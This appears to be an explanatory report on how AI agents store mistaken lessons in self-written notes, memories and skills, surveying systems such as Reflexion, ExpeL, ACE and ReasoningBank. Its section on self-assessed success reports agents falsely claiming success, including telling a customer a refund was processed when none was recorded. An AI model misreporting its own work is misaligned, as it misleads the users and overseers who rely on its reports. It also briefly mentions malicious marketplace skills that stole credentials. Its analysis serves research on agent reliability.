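# How AI agents entrench mistaken lessons in the reflections, memories and skills they write themselves

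## How agents learn from notes they write themselves

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers its developers set during training, and on its context, which is the text it is currently processing. An AI agent is a language model that works in several steps. It issues a command to a tool or a simulated world, receives the result, and issues the next command. By default, an agent retains nothing it learned during a task, because the context is discarded when the task ends and the weights have not changed.

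Since 2023 researchers have got round this by having agents keep notes. After a task the agent writes down its conclusions, and before a later task a program copies some of those notes into the context. The agent then behaves differently even though its weights haven't changed. This method costs little compared with retraining, and it works with commercial models whose weights users cannot access. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives that access problem as one reason for building an early system of this kind.

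An agent can be wrong about whether a task went well, or about why. If nobody checks its notes, it saves the wrong conclusion along with the right ones. It reads that conclusion before a later task, follows it, and may write new notes about the result. A mistaken lesson is entrenched when the agent keeps using it despite evidence against it or chances to correct it.

### From one attempt to the next

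Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory designs, write an agent's choice of action at step t as

aₜ ∼ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ)

Here I denotes the standing instructions, oₜ the agent's current observation, and mₜ what the system has retrieved from memory at this step. The model, π, turns these into a probability for each possible action, and the system draws the action aₜ from those probabilities. A trajectory is the full recorded sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. External memory, M, is the text or code that a system keeps outside the weights. The distinction between M and mₜ matters because a false note in M has no effect until the system retrieves it for a later task.

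That formula covers reading from the store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives a second one for writing to it, Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ). The store's new state depends on its old state M, the agent's input x, its action a, the environment's response o and any reward-like signal r. In a well-designed system, the update U also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. The agent's actions determine what enters the store, and the store shapes the agent's later actions, so, as Du puts it, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

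After an agent acts, it receives a judgement of how it did and then writes a lesson. The judgement may come from environment feedback, which is information on the outcome from the world or an official grader. It may also be self-assessed success, which is a verdict from the agent's own model, or a similar one, without access to the true result. The agent later retrieves the lesson and acts again.

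*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) includes an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through typed commands. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching the drawers, it saw a mug and a desk lamp on desk 1. It took the mug, then went to desk 2 to look for a lamp. There was no lamp there, but the agent tried twice to switch one on, and it failed the task. In its note, it wrote, "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It added that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there next time.

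On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug first, as before, then switched on the lamp and succeeded. The note helped by giving the lamp's location. Its explanation that the agent had searched in the wrong order played no part, because the agent didn't follow its own advice. Shinn and colleagues repeat that explanation in their caption, which is understandable because the note as a whole worked. But the success gives no reason to believe the explanation, and an agent that applied "find the lamp before the object" in other rooms would be following a rule that this episode didn't support.

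### What a stored lesson looks like

The simplest form is the raw episode, a trajectory that the system keeps more or less as it happened. The ExpeL agent stores its successful attempts and, when it gets a new task, retrieves those whose tasks are most similar. To measure similarity, a separate model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Many agent memory systems search this way. The search finds records that resemble the current task, but those may not be the records that help, and Du regards this mismatch as the real bottleneck once a store grows large. An episode also comes without an explanation, so the agent imitates all of it, including unnecessary steps.

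A reflection is a note in which the agent explains why an attempt failed or succeeded, like the one about the lamp. In Reflexion, each note belongs to a single task. The system adds the latest few notes, at most three in the household tests, to the context for the next attempt at that task, without a search.

General rules are supposed to hold for tasks the agent has not yet seen. ExpeL, a system by Zhao and colleagues, shows a model one failed and one successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes from different tasks, and has it edit a list of rules. Rewriting several episodes into a shorter general lesson is called consolidation. The entire list is then placed in the context of every later task, so a misleading rule reaches all of them, including tasks unlike the episodes behind it, whereas a misleading episode reaches only the tasks that resemble it.

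A skill is a stored procedure, written as code or instructions, that the agent can reuse. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that writes programs for jobs such as crafting a stone shovel. It saves a program once a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 has confirmed that the job is done. Voyager indexes each program by an embedding of its description and retrieves the five best matches for a new task. Because it searches the descriptions rather than the code, it will still retrieve a program that doesn't do what its description says.

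The word "skill" has since come into wider use. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes a skill from a tool (one operation with a fixed interface), a plan (drawn up for one task and then dropped) and an episodic memory (a record of what happened). It defines a skill as having conditions for when to start and when to stop. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), however, counts six different things that papers call skills, including small sets of additional weights. This report covers only skills kept outside the weights.

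### From a simulated town to skill files

*Generative Agents* (2023), by Park, O'Brien and colleagues, describes a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. Everything a character perceives goes into a time-stamped list. Before a character acts, the system adds three scores for each entry to choose which ones the model reads. Relevance is the similarity of embeddings. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives an entry when it is stored. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the system last retrieved the entry, so retrieving an entry makes it easier to retrieve again.

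The model draws general conclusions from its records whenever the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a simulated day. It adds these conclusions to the same list, with pointers to the entries they are based on. Later conclusions can build on earlier ones, which forms a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them. Here "reflection" means any such conclusion, not only an explanation of success or failure.

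Behaviour in the town could be judged as more or less believable, but not as right or wrong. Reflexion applied self-written notes to tasks that an agent can pass or fail, Voyager stored programs instead of notes, and ExpeL carried lessons from one task to others. Luo and colleagues describe this development as moving from storage (keeping trajectories) to reflection (criticising them) to experience (abstracting from many at once), with newer methods still using older ones.

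Later papers often discuss two designs from 2025. One is *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model labels each attempt a success or a failure without seeing the true result. The agent then extracts several lessons from the attempt, including warnings from failures, and the system adds them to the store. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the main content. Ouyang and colleagues report higher success rates in web browsing and software repair than with earlier kinds of memory.

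*Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes a model that rewrote its entire memory after every task. At one step the memory held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and the agent scored 66.7 per cent. At the next, the model had compressed the memory to 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent of an agent with no such memory. To avoid this, ACE keeps a "playbook" of separate entries and changes them one at a time. One instance of the model solves tasks, a second draws lessons from the trajectories, and a third turns the lessons into entries. Each entry has counters for how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. This design protects notes from careless rewriting, but it protects mistaken notes as well as sound ones unless something else removes them.

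Coding agents brought the idea into everyday software. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced a format in which a skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains instructions and sometimes references to scripts and other documents. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill, reads the full file if it seems relevant to the task, and opens the other documents as needed. Anthropic made the format an open standard on December 18. A day later, Willison (2025), who blogs about AI tools, found Cursor, GitHub and VS Code listed among the adopters on the standard's homepage. By December 20, OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex.

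People can write such files by hand, but Anthropic also advises users to have its model, Claude, record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. The company hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Research has moved quickly in that direction. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey of changing skill libraries, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

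Skill folders also pass from user to user, so attackers can spread harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered an agent marketplace and stole passwords and keys. This report covers errors that arise without an attacker, when an agent draws mistaken conclusions from its own work, and leaves planted skills and memories to security research. Training a model on text that it or another model produced can also pass on errors, but it does so by changing the weights. A false lesson in external memory remains text or code that someone can find, read and delete, although deleting it may not undo what it has already caused.

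### The test beds

Most of the experiments use a handful of standard environments.

- ALFWorld, the household of the mug and the lamp, asks an agent to find, move, heat, cool or examine objects by typed commands.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request.
- ScienceWorld is a text-based world of school science, with tasks such as boiling a substance or testing whether it conducts electricity.
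- AppWorld simulates everyday applications such as email and a file system, which the agent operates by writing code.
- HumanEval gives a model descriptions of short Python functions to write and runs tests on the results.
- ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle sets, at first grids of coloured squares in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and in its third version interactive environments.

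All of them have an official check of whether an attempt succeeded. Researchers can withhold the result from the agent, let it judge its own attempt, and then count how often it was wrong. An agent answering someone's email rarely has such a check.

### Four premises

Why should anyone expect an agent to get better by reading its own notes? The designs differ, but the argument behind them comes to this:

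- The outcome premise: the agent knows whether it succeeded.
- The diagnosis premise: it can tell why.
- The scope premise: it can tell where the lesson applies.
- The correction premise: later experience will correct what it got wrong.

The best reason to accept the argument is that such agents often improve. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6 per cent over strong alternatives on agent tasks, where ACE could learn from the results of running its code, without labelled answers. But an average gain doesn't show that individual entries are correct, because a store can contain many false lessons and still do more good than harm. However, in SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. That loss is small, and we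 can't tell from the figure alone which premise failed.

Shinn and colleagues say a disadvantage of their method is that it depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself. They also say useful reflection is difficult because it requires knowing where the mistake occurred. In reinforcement learning, working out which of many actions produced a result is called the credit assignment problem.

The ExpeL prompt instructs the model not to mention the attempts a rule comes from, because all rules should be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE". This removes the details that would show a later reader where the rule had been tried. The characters in *Generative Agents*, by contrast, keep pointers to their evidence.

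The premise that agents will correct their mistaken notes matters most, because if it held, the other kinds of error would be temporary. Several systems include ways to make such corrections. In ExpeL, a new rule starts with an importance count of two. Upvotes and edits raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the system removes a rule when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added this process because even successful attempts can mislead. But their prompt tells the model to downvote a rule that contradicts or duplicates other rules, and a rule can fail in use without doing either.

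ACE comes closer, because it counts how often the agent marks each entry as helpful or harmful. When *AgentStream* (2026) tested ACE on streams of tasks, the prompt included the instruction "Prefer high-helpful, low-harmful bullets". But the agent assigns the marks itself, so any mistake it makes about outcomes or their causes carries over into the counts. ACE is weaker still at removing entries. Zhang and colleagues describe a step that prunes near-duplicates, but this does not remove a false entry that has no near-duplicate. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released ACE code only appends entries and does no effective pruning; for its own experiments it capped the playbook at 100 entries. ReasoningBank is designed to add entries without removing any.

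The following sections test these premises against the experiments, beginning with whether an agent knows that it has succeeded.

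## Self-assessed success and feedback from the environment

An agent that has just finished a task usually has some evidence of how it went. What varies is how much of that evidence is a model's opinion. From least to most, the signals are:

1. An official outcome. A grader outside the agent's control compares the result with a specification, for instance by running a software project's tests or checking the final state of a database.
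2. Raw observations. The agent sees an error message, a web page or a camera image and has to work out what it means for the task.
3. Checks the agent writes itself. An agent that has written a function can also write tests for it. A computer runs the tests, but the model chose what to test and which answers count as correct.
4. Another model's verdict. A separate model, known as an LLM judge, reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task.
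5. The agent's own verdict. The model that did the work, or a copy of it, makes that decision.

Designers often settle for the agent's own verdict because they can get one for any task. Voyager and ReasoningBank both rely on such verdicts. ReasoningBank's judge receives the user's request, the trajectory, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that chooses among five kinds of memory. One is a version of ReasoningBank in which the model again judges its own attempts. The benchmark computes a reward for every attempt, but the learning system never receives it.

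The list ranks signals by how much they depend on a model's opinion, which is not quite the same as ranking them by accuracy, because official graders also make mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites an audit of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which 27 to 78 per cent of the official successes broke some procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. An agent with full access to those outcomes would have stored the violations as examples to follow.

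### When "OK" means only that the call worked

Suppose a customer named Maria Lopez asks an agent to move her hotel booking to 12 May. The database lists two customers with that name. The agent picks the wrong one and submits the change, and the booking system returns "OK".

The message comes from the environment and is true, because the system did change a record, but it shows only that the call succeeded. The agent itself assumes that this was the right record. If it reads the booking back to check, it sees 12 May, because it looks up the same wrong record. A test it writes will pass if it contains the same record number. A second model reading the trajectory sees a request, a plausible change, an "OK" and a polite closing message, and can catch the mistake only if it compares the two customers' details. A grader that compares the whole database with the intended state will catch it, because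 the wrong record was changed and the right one was not. Ms Lopez will also catch it when she arrives at the hotel, but by then the agent may have stored its lesson and used it for other guests.

A signal is evidence of success only if it would have looked different had the task failed. "OK" would have appeared either way, so it isn't evidence of success here.

Advani studied failures that agents report as successes. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. He collected 9,876 trajectories from eight model families on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which a simulated user asks for help and a program checks the final state. Of the 1,730 failed attempts, 616 ended with the agent claiming success. These false successes made up 45 per cent of failures in airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but only 3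 per cent in telecom.

In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated user can also inspect and change things, so it can tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work. This may be why agents there rarely claimed a success they had not achieved. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because he had one such domain and 15 false successes in it.

Advani also used AppWorld, where an agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so no one has to interpret its closing words. In the 1,879 failed attempts with such an entry, the agent wrote "success" 1,425 times (75.8 per cent). Typically, it made a series of calls that read data and then reported completion, without making any call that changed anything. The 75.8 per cent figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and from the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Advani excluded two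 other designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result.

### Why hard tasks fill memory with worse material

How many of the successes in a store are real depends on the judge, but it also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a fraction st are real successes that enter the store as successes. A fraction 1 − s are failures, and the judge lets through f of them, which adds (1 − s)f false ones. The real share of the stored successes is therefore

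st / (st + (1 − s)f)

Suppose a judge accepts 85 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of failures. If the agent succeeds on 40 per cent of tasks, accepted successes make up 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 of all attempts and accepted failures make up 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, so about 35 per cent of the stored successes are false. If the agent succeeds on 20 per cent of tasks, the shares are 0.17 and 0.24, and about 59 per cent of the stored successes are false.

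| True success rate | Attempts the judge calls successful | Verdicts that are correct | Stored successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 82% | 8% |
| 60% | 63% | 79% | 19% |
| 40% | 52% | 76% | 35% |
| 20% | 41% | 73% | 59% |

The judge is equally good in every row. From top to bottom, its accuracy falls by only nine points, while the false share of the stored successes rises sevenfold. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how many stored successes are false. An agent that relies on these verdicts also overestimates its success on hard tasks, counting 41 successes in 100 attempts when it achieved 20.

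By the same arithmetic, warnings are more dependable on hard tasks. At a success rate of 40 per cent, about one in eight attempts judged to be failures had actually succeeded, compared with about one in twenty at a success rate of 20 per cent. A system that stores only successes does not benefit from this, because it keeps no warnings.

When agents succeed at most of their tasks, most of their claims of success can be true even if they often misreport their failures. In the airline tasks, the customer-service agents succeeded 1,404 times and falsely claimed success about 177 times, in nearly half of their failures. If they also claimed every real success, 11 per cent of their claims were false.

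The value of f may fall as tasks get harder, because agents may fail at hard tasks in more obvious ways. There is some evidence for this on AppWorld, where the share of failures that agents reported as successes fell by about a fifth, from 88.2 per cent on the easiest tasks to 70.1 per cent on the hardest. But a drop of that size would be too small to offset a fall in the success rate from 40 to 20 per cent. The number of failures for each success would rise from 1.5 to 4, so f would have to fall by more than three fifths to keep the share of false successes in memory from rising.

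### How well models judge an attempt

Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on tau2-bench trajectories. Depending on the test, the judge read the whole trajectory, everything except the closing message, or only the user's requests and the tool outputs. Some tests also required the judge to follow a checklist or go through the conversation turn by turn.

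He reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge scores each trajectory by how likely it is to have failed, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counted as half. A perfect judge gets 1, random guessing gets 0.5, and a judge below 0.5 tends to score real successes as more likely to have failed.

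Sonnet 4.5 scored highest among the judges, at 0.640, when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.632 when given the official task specification, which the agent never had. GPT-4o scored 0.488 when reading the full trajectory.

These figures cover the hardest part of judging, because they leave out the failures that agents admitted. Judges recognise those easily, so over all attempts they do better than an AUROC of 0.64 suggests. This does little to protect a memory, because admitted failures are unlikely to be stored as successes anyway, and the failures that are stored that way are mostly the ones that look like successes.

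The way the agent reports its result seems to explain much of the problem. Advani compared two groups of failures, one in which the agent claimed success and one in which it admitted failure. A judge that considered only the outcome would treat them alike and score about 0.5. Scores ran from 0.18 to 0.30 in every combination of judge and instructions, so judges consistently rated the failures as more successful when the agent claimed success.

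Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, which he takes as a second demonstration that they fail. That conclusion is weaker because the comparison is again between two groups of failures, so a judge that correctly called every attempt a failure would also score near 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 are stronger evidence, such as the 0.274 that Sonnet 4.5 scored after being told that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change.

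The trajectories did contain better clues. A simple statistical classifier, which counts words and word pairs and weights them by rarity, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged the tenth of trajectories it scored as most suspicious, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, against 13 per cent for the best judge, although half of those it flagged were not false successes. But the classifier learned from attempts with known outcomes, which an agent without a grader does not have. Its score also fell to about 0.7 or lower when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

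A judge's reliability also changes with the agent it assesses. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) examined 35 public submissions of one coding agent, differing mainly in the underlying model, on 250 real software issues. Three judges read each proposed patch, and the project's own tests supplied the official outcome. The judges accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents, even after adjusting for the difficulty of the issue. In a follow-up with eight configurations of a different coding agent, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.944 (1 means the two orderings match exactly). Both parts used the same issues, and the finding is observational. A natural explanation is that a better agent's mistakes look more like correct work.

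As an agent improves, s rises, which lowers the false share of its stored successes, but f also rises, which increases that share. Suppose s rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and f from 0.30 to 0.45. The false share then falls from 35 to 26 per cent, whereas it would have fallen to 19 per cent if f had stayed constant.

A developer also cannot measure the judge's errors once and use that measurement to correct later scores. When Li corrected the judged score of a new version of the coding agent using the judge's error rates on an old version, the error in the comparison between the two versions grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

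### What it costs to do without true outcomes

Bad verdicts matter only if they make the agent worse at later tasks. Three experiments measure this by running the same memory system with and without official outcomes.

Ouyang and colleagues checked ReasoningBank's judge on 187 online-shopping tasks and found it right 72.7 per cent of the time. They then replaced it with simulated judges that gave the true label in a set share of cases, from 50 per cent (guessing) to 100 per cent, and the opposite label in the rest. The agent did best with fully accurate labels, but its success rate hardly changed between 70 and 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers conclude that the method is robust to such noise.

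This result is surprising, because the label in their system determines which of two prompts the model receives. The model has to explain why the attempt worked if it was labelled a success, and what went wrong if it was labelled a failure. After a false success, it has to explain something that never happened, and it may write up to three lessons from that explanation. Perhaps many of the lessons are general enough to be useful whatever the label was. Advice to check the full order history before answering, for example, is sound either way. The test could also easily have missed a modest loss, since the standard error is about 3.7 points with 187 tasks and a success rate near 50 per cent.

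A more serious limitation is that the simulated errors were random, whereas real judges' errors follow patterns. Imagine 100 attempts, of which 27 fail because the agent never presses "Save". A judge that overlooks this but gets everything else right is 73 per cent accurate. A judge that makes 27 mistakes at random is equally accurate. With the random judge, about 7 of the 27 unsaved attempts enter memory as successes, and the other 20 produce warnings about saving. With the systematic judge, all 27 enter as successes and nothing in memory contradicts them, so the agent learns that saving is unnecessary.

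Advani's results show one such pattern: confident language led to more favourable verdicts regardless of what had happened. Li found others. In a customer-service comparison, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that does not count towards the official reward. When an agent judges itself, it may also repeat its own errors in the verdict, which a later section discusses.

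ReasoningBank's main results came from the real judge, including any patterns in its mistakes, and memory still raised success on the shopping tasks from 39.0 to 49.7 per cent. The judge's errors evidently did not ruin the system, but they may still have hurt performance on particular kinds of task, which an average would not reveal.

The second experiment used a real model's verdicts throughout. *HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) describes a memory that links the steps and skills from each attempt, so that an agent can find skills that recur across similar tasks. In the main experiments, the system learned from the true outcome of every task, following earlier work. Because users may not have the true outcomes, the paper also tests a version in which the agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged its own attempts. This version kept between 87.7 and 96.8 per cent of the original success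 rate, a loss the paper calls modest.

That way of counting credits the memory with everything GPT-4o could do without one. Xu and colleagues also report success rates without memory, so it is possible to calculate how much of the gain from memory survived.

| Benchmark | No memory | Memory with true outcomes | Memory with self-judged outcomes | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBench (planning and tool use) | 54.00% | 62.00% | 60.00% | 75% |
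| GAIA (questions that need browsing and tools) | 32.73% | 44.24% | 38.87% | 53% |
| WebWalkerQA (finding answers on websites) | 46.47% | 51.18% | 47.33% | 18% |

On WebWalkerQA, the self-judging agent kept 92.4 per cent of the success rate but less than a fifth of the improvement. The remaining gain of 0.86 points amounts to one or two tasks out of 170. The individual shares are rough because the samples are small, and the 75 per cent on xBench reflects a difference of two tasks in a hundred. Still, the improvement shrank on all three benchmarks, and on two of them it fell by roughly half or more.

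Xu and colleagues suggest that the loss was limited because their system ranks skills higher when they appear in several of the attempts it retrieves, which reduces the influence of an occasional mislabelled attempt. This should work well against scattered errors. But if a judge accepts the same kind of failure every time, the bad skill will recur, so the system will rank it higher.

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three experiments, used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. After each attempt, the model rewrote a text memory of at most 32 kilobytes, and it normally learned from the benchmark whether the attempt had succeeded. For eight tasks, the researchers also ran a version that withheld this information. Over a series of 20 scenes per task, the success rate was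 73.8 per cent with official outcomes and 65.0 per cent without them.

On the four tasks that demand high precision, such as inserting a peg, the combined success rate was 52.5 per cent with or without official outcomes. The whole loss came from the other four, such as loading a dishwasher, where success fell from about 95 to about 78 per cent. In the last five scenes of those four tasks, a robot with no such memory succeeded 35 per cent of the time, one that had learned without official outcomes 80 per cent, and one that had learned with them 95 per cent, so self-assessment preserved three quarters of the gain.

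This is the best result for self-assessment so far, and the conditions help to explain it. The robot's model saw new images after every command, so it could often see whether the peg was in the hole. It also had a description of what the finished task should look like, which it had written from a demonstration. The benchmark also stops an attempt as soon as the task is complete. If an attempt ends before the step limit and the model didn't end it, that strongly suggests success, so the version without official outcomes may have received some of that information anyway. A customer-service agent that changes a booking has no image showing whether it changed the right one, and its attempt doesn't end automatically when it succeeds.

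In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. The revisions did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. Some earlier experiments had found improvements, but Huang and colleagues explained that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so no right answer could be changed to a wrong one.

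The finding applied to 2023 models that received no new information between the first answer and the revision. The robot experiment is good evidence that an agent can correct itself after observing its environment. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, but in Advani's data this training did not guarantee reliable self-assessment. Among the eight model families, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained specifically to reason. When Qwen falsely reported success, it reasoned that the requested action should have worked and then told the customer that it had, without checking the database.

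## Wrong diagnoses in reflections on failure

An agent that knows it has failed still has to work out why. If it took thirty actions in a simulated kitchen and didn't finish the task, the mistake could be in any of those actions or in the plan behind them. Reflexion depends on the agent diagnosing its mistakes correctly more directly than most designs do, because it writes notes only after failures.

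### How Reflexion turns a failure into a note

The method repeats five steps:

1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator judges the attempt, usually as a success or a failure.
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the verdict and the earlier notes. It then writes a new note about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The system adds the note to memory and shows the agent only the latest one to three.
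5. The actor starts the same task again with those notes in its context.

The cycle ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The evaluator differs from task to task.

| Tasks | What counts as a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The environment has not reported completion, and either a fixed rule or a language model decides that the agent is stuck. The rule applies when an action gets the same response more than three times in a row, or after 30 actions. |
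| HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) | The answer does not exactly match the reference answer. |
| Short programs | The code fails at least one of up to six tests that the model wrote itself. |
| WebShop | The benchmark reports no success. |

The code that Shinn and colleagues released has no step for withdrawing a misleading note. The model stops receiving a note once three newer ones have replaced it, but it reads the notes it still has when it writes a new one, so it can copy a false explanation into the new note.

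The notes did help on several tasks. When the fixed rule evaluated its attempts, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while an agent that could retry but kept no notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On HotpotQA, adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 points over showing the agent only its last attempt. These gains don't show that the explanations were correct, since a note can help by recording where an object is even if it misdiagnoses the failure.

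Programming tasks show how much reflections depend on knowing whether the attempt succeeded. On 50 difficult Rust problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60 per cent. Writing and running tests without reflecting left that figure unchanged, while doing both raised it to 68 per cent. Reflecting without tests lowered it to 52 per cent. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests the agent couldn't tell when its code was correct, so it kept making harmful edits. However, each 8-point difference represents only four problems.

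The tests that the model wrote for itself passed some incorrect programs and failed some correct ones. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed were incorrect, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. Reflexion scored 77.1 per cent on MBPP, below the 80.1 per cent of GPT-4 alone. Of the programs that failed their tests, 59 per cent on MBPP and 40 per cent on HumanEval were correct, so the model had to explain a failure that had not happened. Shinn and colleagues consider failing correct programs the less serious error, because the model may notice that the test is wrong and leave the code alone.

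On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four attempts at 100 shopping requests because the agent wasn't improving or writing helpful reflections. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that demand very varied behaviour. Here, the agent had to find new ways to phrase a search when the shop's search engine misinterpreted the first one.

### The mug and the tomato

Three years later, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined the notes in the published Reflexion logs. In *Honest Lying*, they describe what they call memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false explanation of its failure and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people who mistake something they made up for something they observed.

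To find such cases, they measured how often an agent repeated itself. The reflection repetition rate for one task is

RRR = (notes after the first that closely match an earlier note) / (all notes after the first)

Two notes match closely if a text comparison gives them a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. If an agent writes five notes and two of the last four closely match an earlier one, the rate of close matches is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call the memory "frozen" when this rate is 0.5 or higher.

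In the ALFWorld logs, the agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 tasks, and its memory was frozen in 16 of those 50. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks named the object that the task was about.

In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The environment stated this at the start of every attempt, but the agent spent 14 attempts pursuing a different task, involving a tomato and a microwave, and all 14 of its notes were about that task. The verdict of failure was correct each time, but the agent was wrong about what its task was.

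The repetition rate doesn't measure whether a note is true. An agent that repeats a correct diagnosis it can't act on will score high, and one that rewords a false diagnosis each time will score low. Dixit and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between the rate and the number of attempts a task took. Part of that correlation arises because an agent that fails more often writes more notes, so each new note has more earlier ones to resemble.

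### Did the false notes cause the failures?

Dixit and colleagues tested whether the 16 frozen tasks were simply too hard for the model. They reran them with gpt-3.5-turbo, which they say produced the original logs, and wiped its memory before each of ten attempts. The model solved two tasks, both about examining an object under a lamp, in one attempt each, compared with seven and eight in the logs. The other 14 remained unsolved, and the researchers conclude that these were beyond the model with or without memory. By their account, bad notes made the difference in 2 of the 16 cases.

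Their own figures don't fit this account. According to a summary row, the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but 12 of the 16 original solving times in the same table are below ten. The times add up to 121, which is also the number of notes. That makes sense if the agent wrote one note after each failure and stopped once it succeeded, as the released code does. In that case, an agent that wrote only two notes in a run of 15 attempts must have succeeded on the third.

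The original agent apparently solved at least 12 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts with those notes in its context, while the new run without memory solved 2. The tasks the new run failed can't all have been too hard. Either the notes were more useful than they look, or the new run differed in some other way, such as the version of the model.

A simpler explanation may be that the researchers compared the notes with the wrong tasks. They took each task's target object from the name of the directory that holds its game file, not from the task text in the log. If the logs were numbered in a different order from the files, the researchers compared the notes for one task with the target object of another. Every note would then seem to name the wrong object, and the agent would succeed despite notes that looked irrelevant. Rerunning a task by its log number would also run a different task. This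 is only a conjecture, and one detail counts against it. In three of the frozen tasks, the notes named the right destination but the wrong object, which a mismatch would produce only by chance. Shinn and colleagues put the logs online, so anyone can check by reading the task line in each one.

Even the two lamp tasks are weak evidence of harm. Dixit and colleagues chose tasks that had mostly gone badly, and some of those would go better on a second run by luck alone. They also compared the new run with old logs, though it would have been fairer to compare it with a fresh run with memory switched on.

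The evidence that the agent repeated itself is stronger, because it depends only on the text of the notes. The agent often wrote nearly the same note again after the first had failed to help. On WebShop, it did this in 55 of 67 tasks. More than half of the notes in those tasks described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement (size, colour or price) the agent had missed.

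### Does more detailed feedback help?

Dixit and colleagues blame wrong diagnoses on the kind of feedback the agent receives. A verdict of "failed" doesn't show which step was wrong, so the model invents a plausible explanation. A failed test, by contrast, identifies an input and the result the program should have given. Their comparison gives this idea some support.

| Tasks | Feedback | Tasks with frozen memory |
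|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| ALFWorld | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| HumanEval | Failed tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The gap between ALFWorld and HumanEval could be due to chance, because it is based on four HumanEval problems. The tasks also differ in many ways besides their feedback. Detailed feedback can also be wrong, as it was when Reflexion's own tests rejected correct programs.

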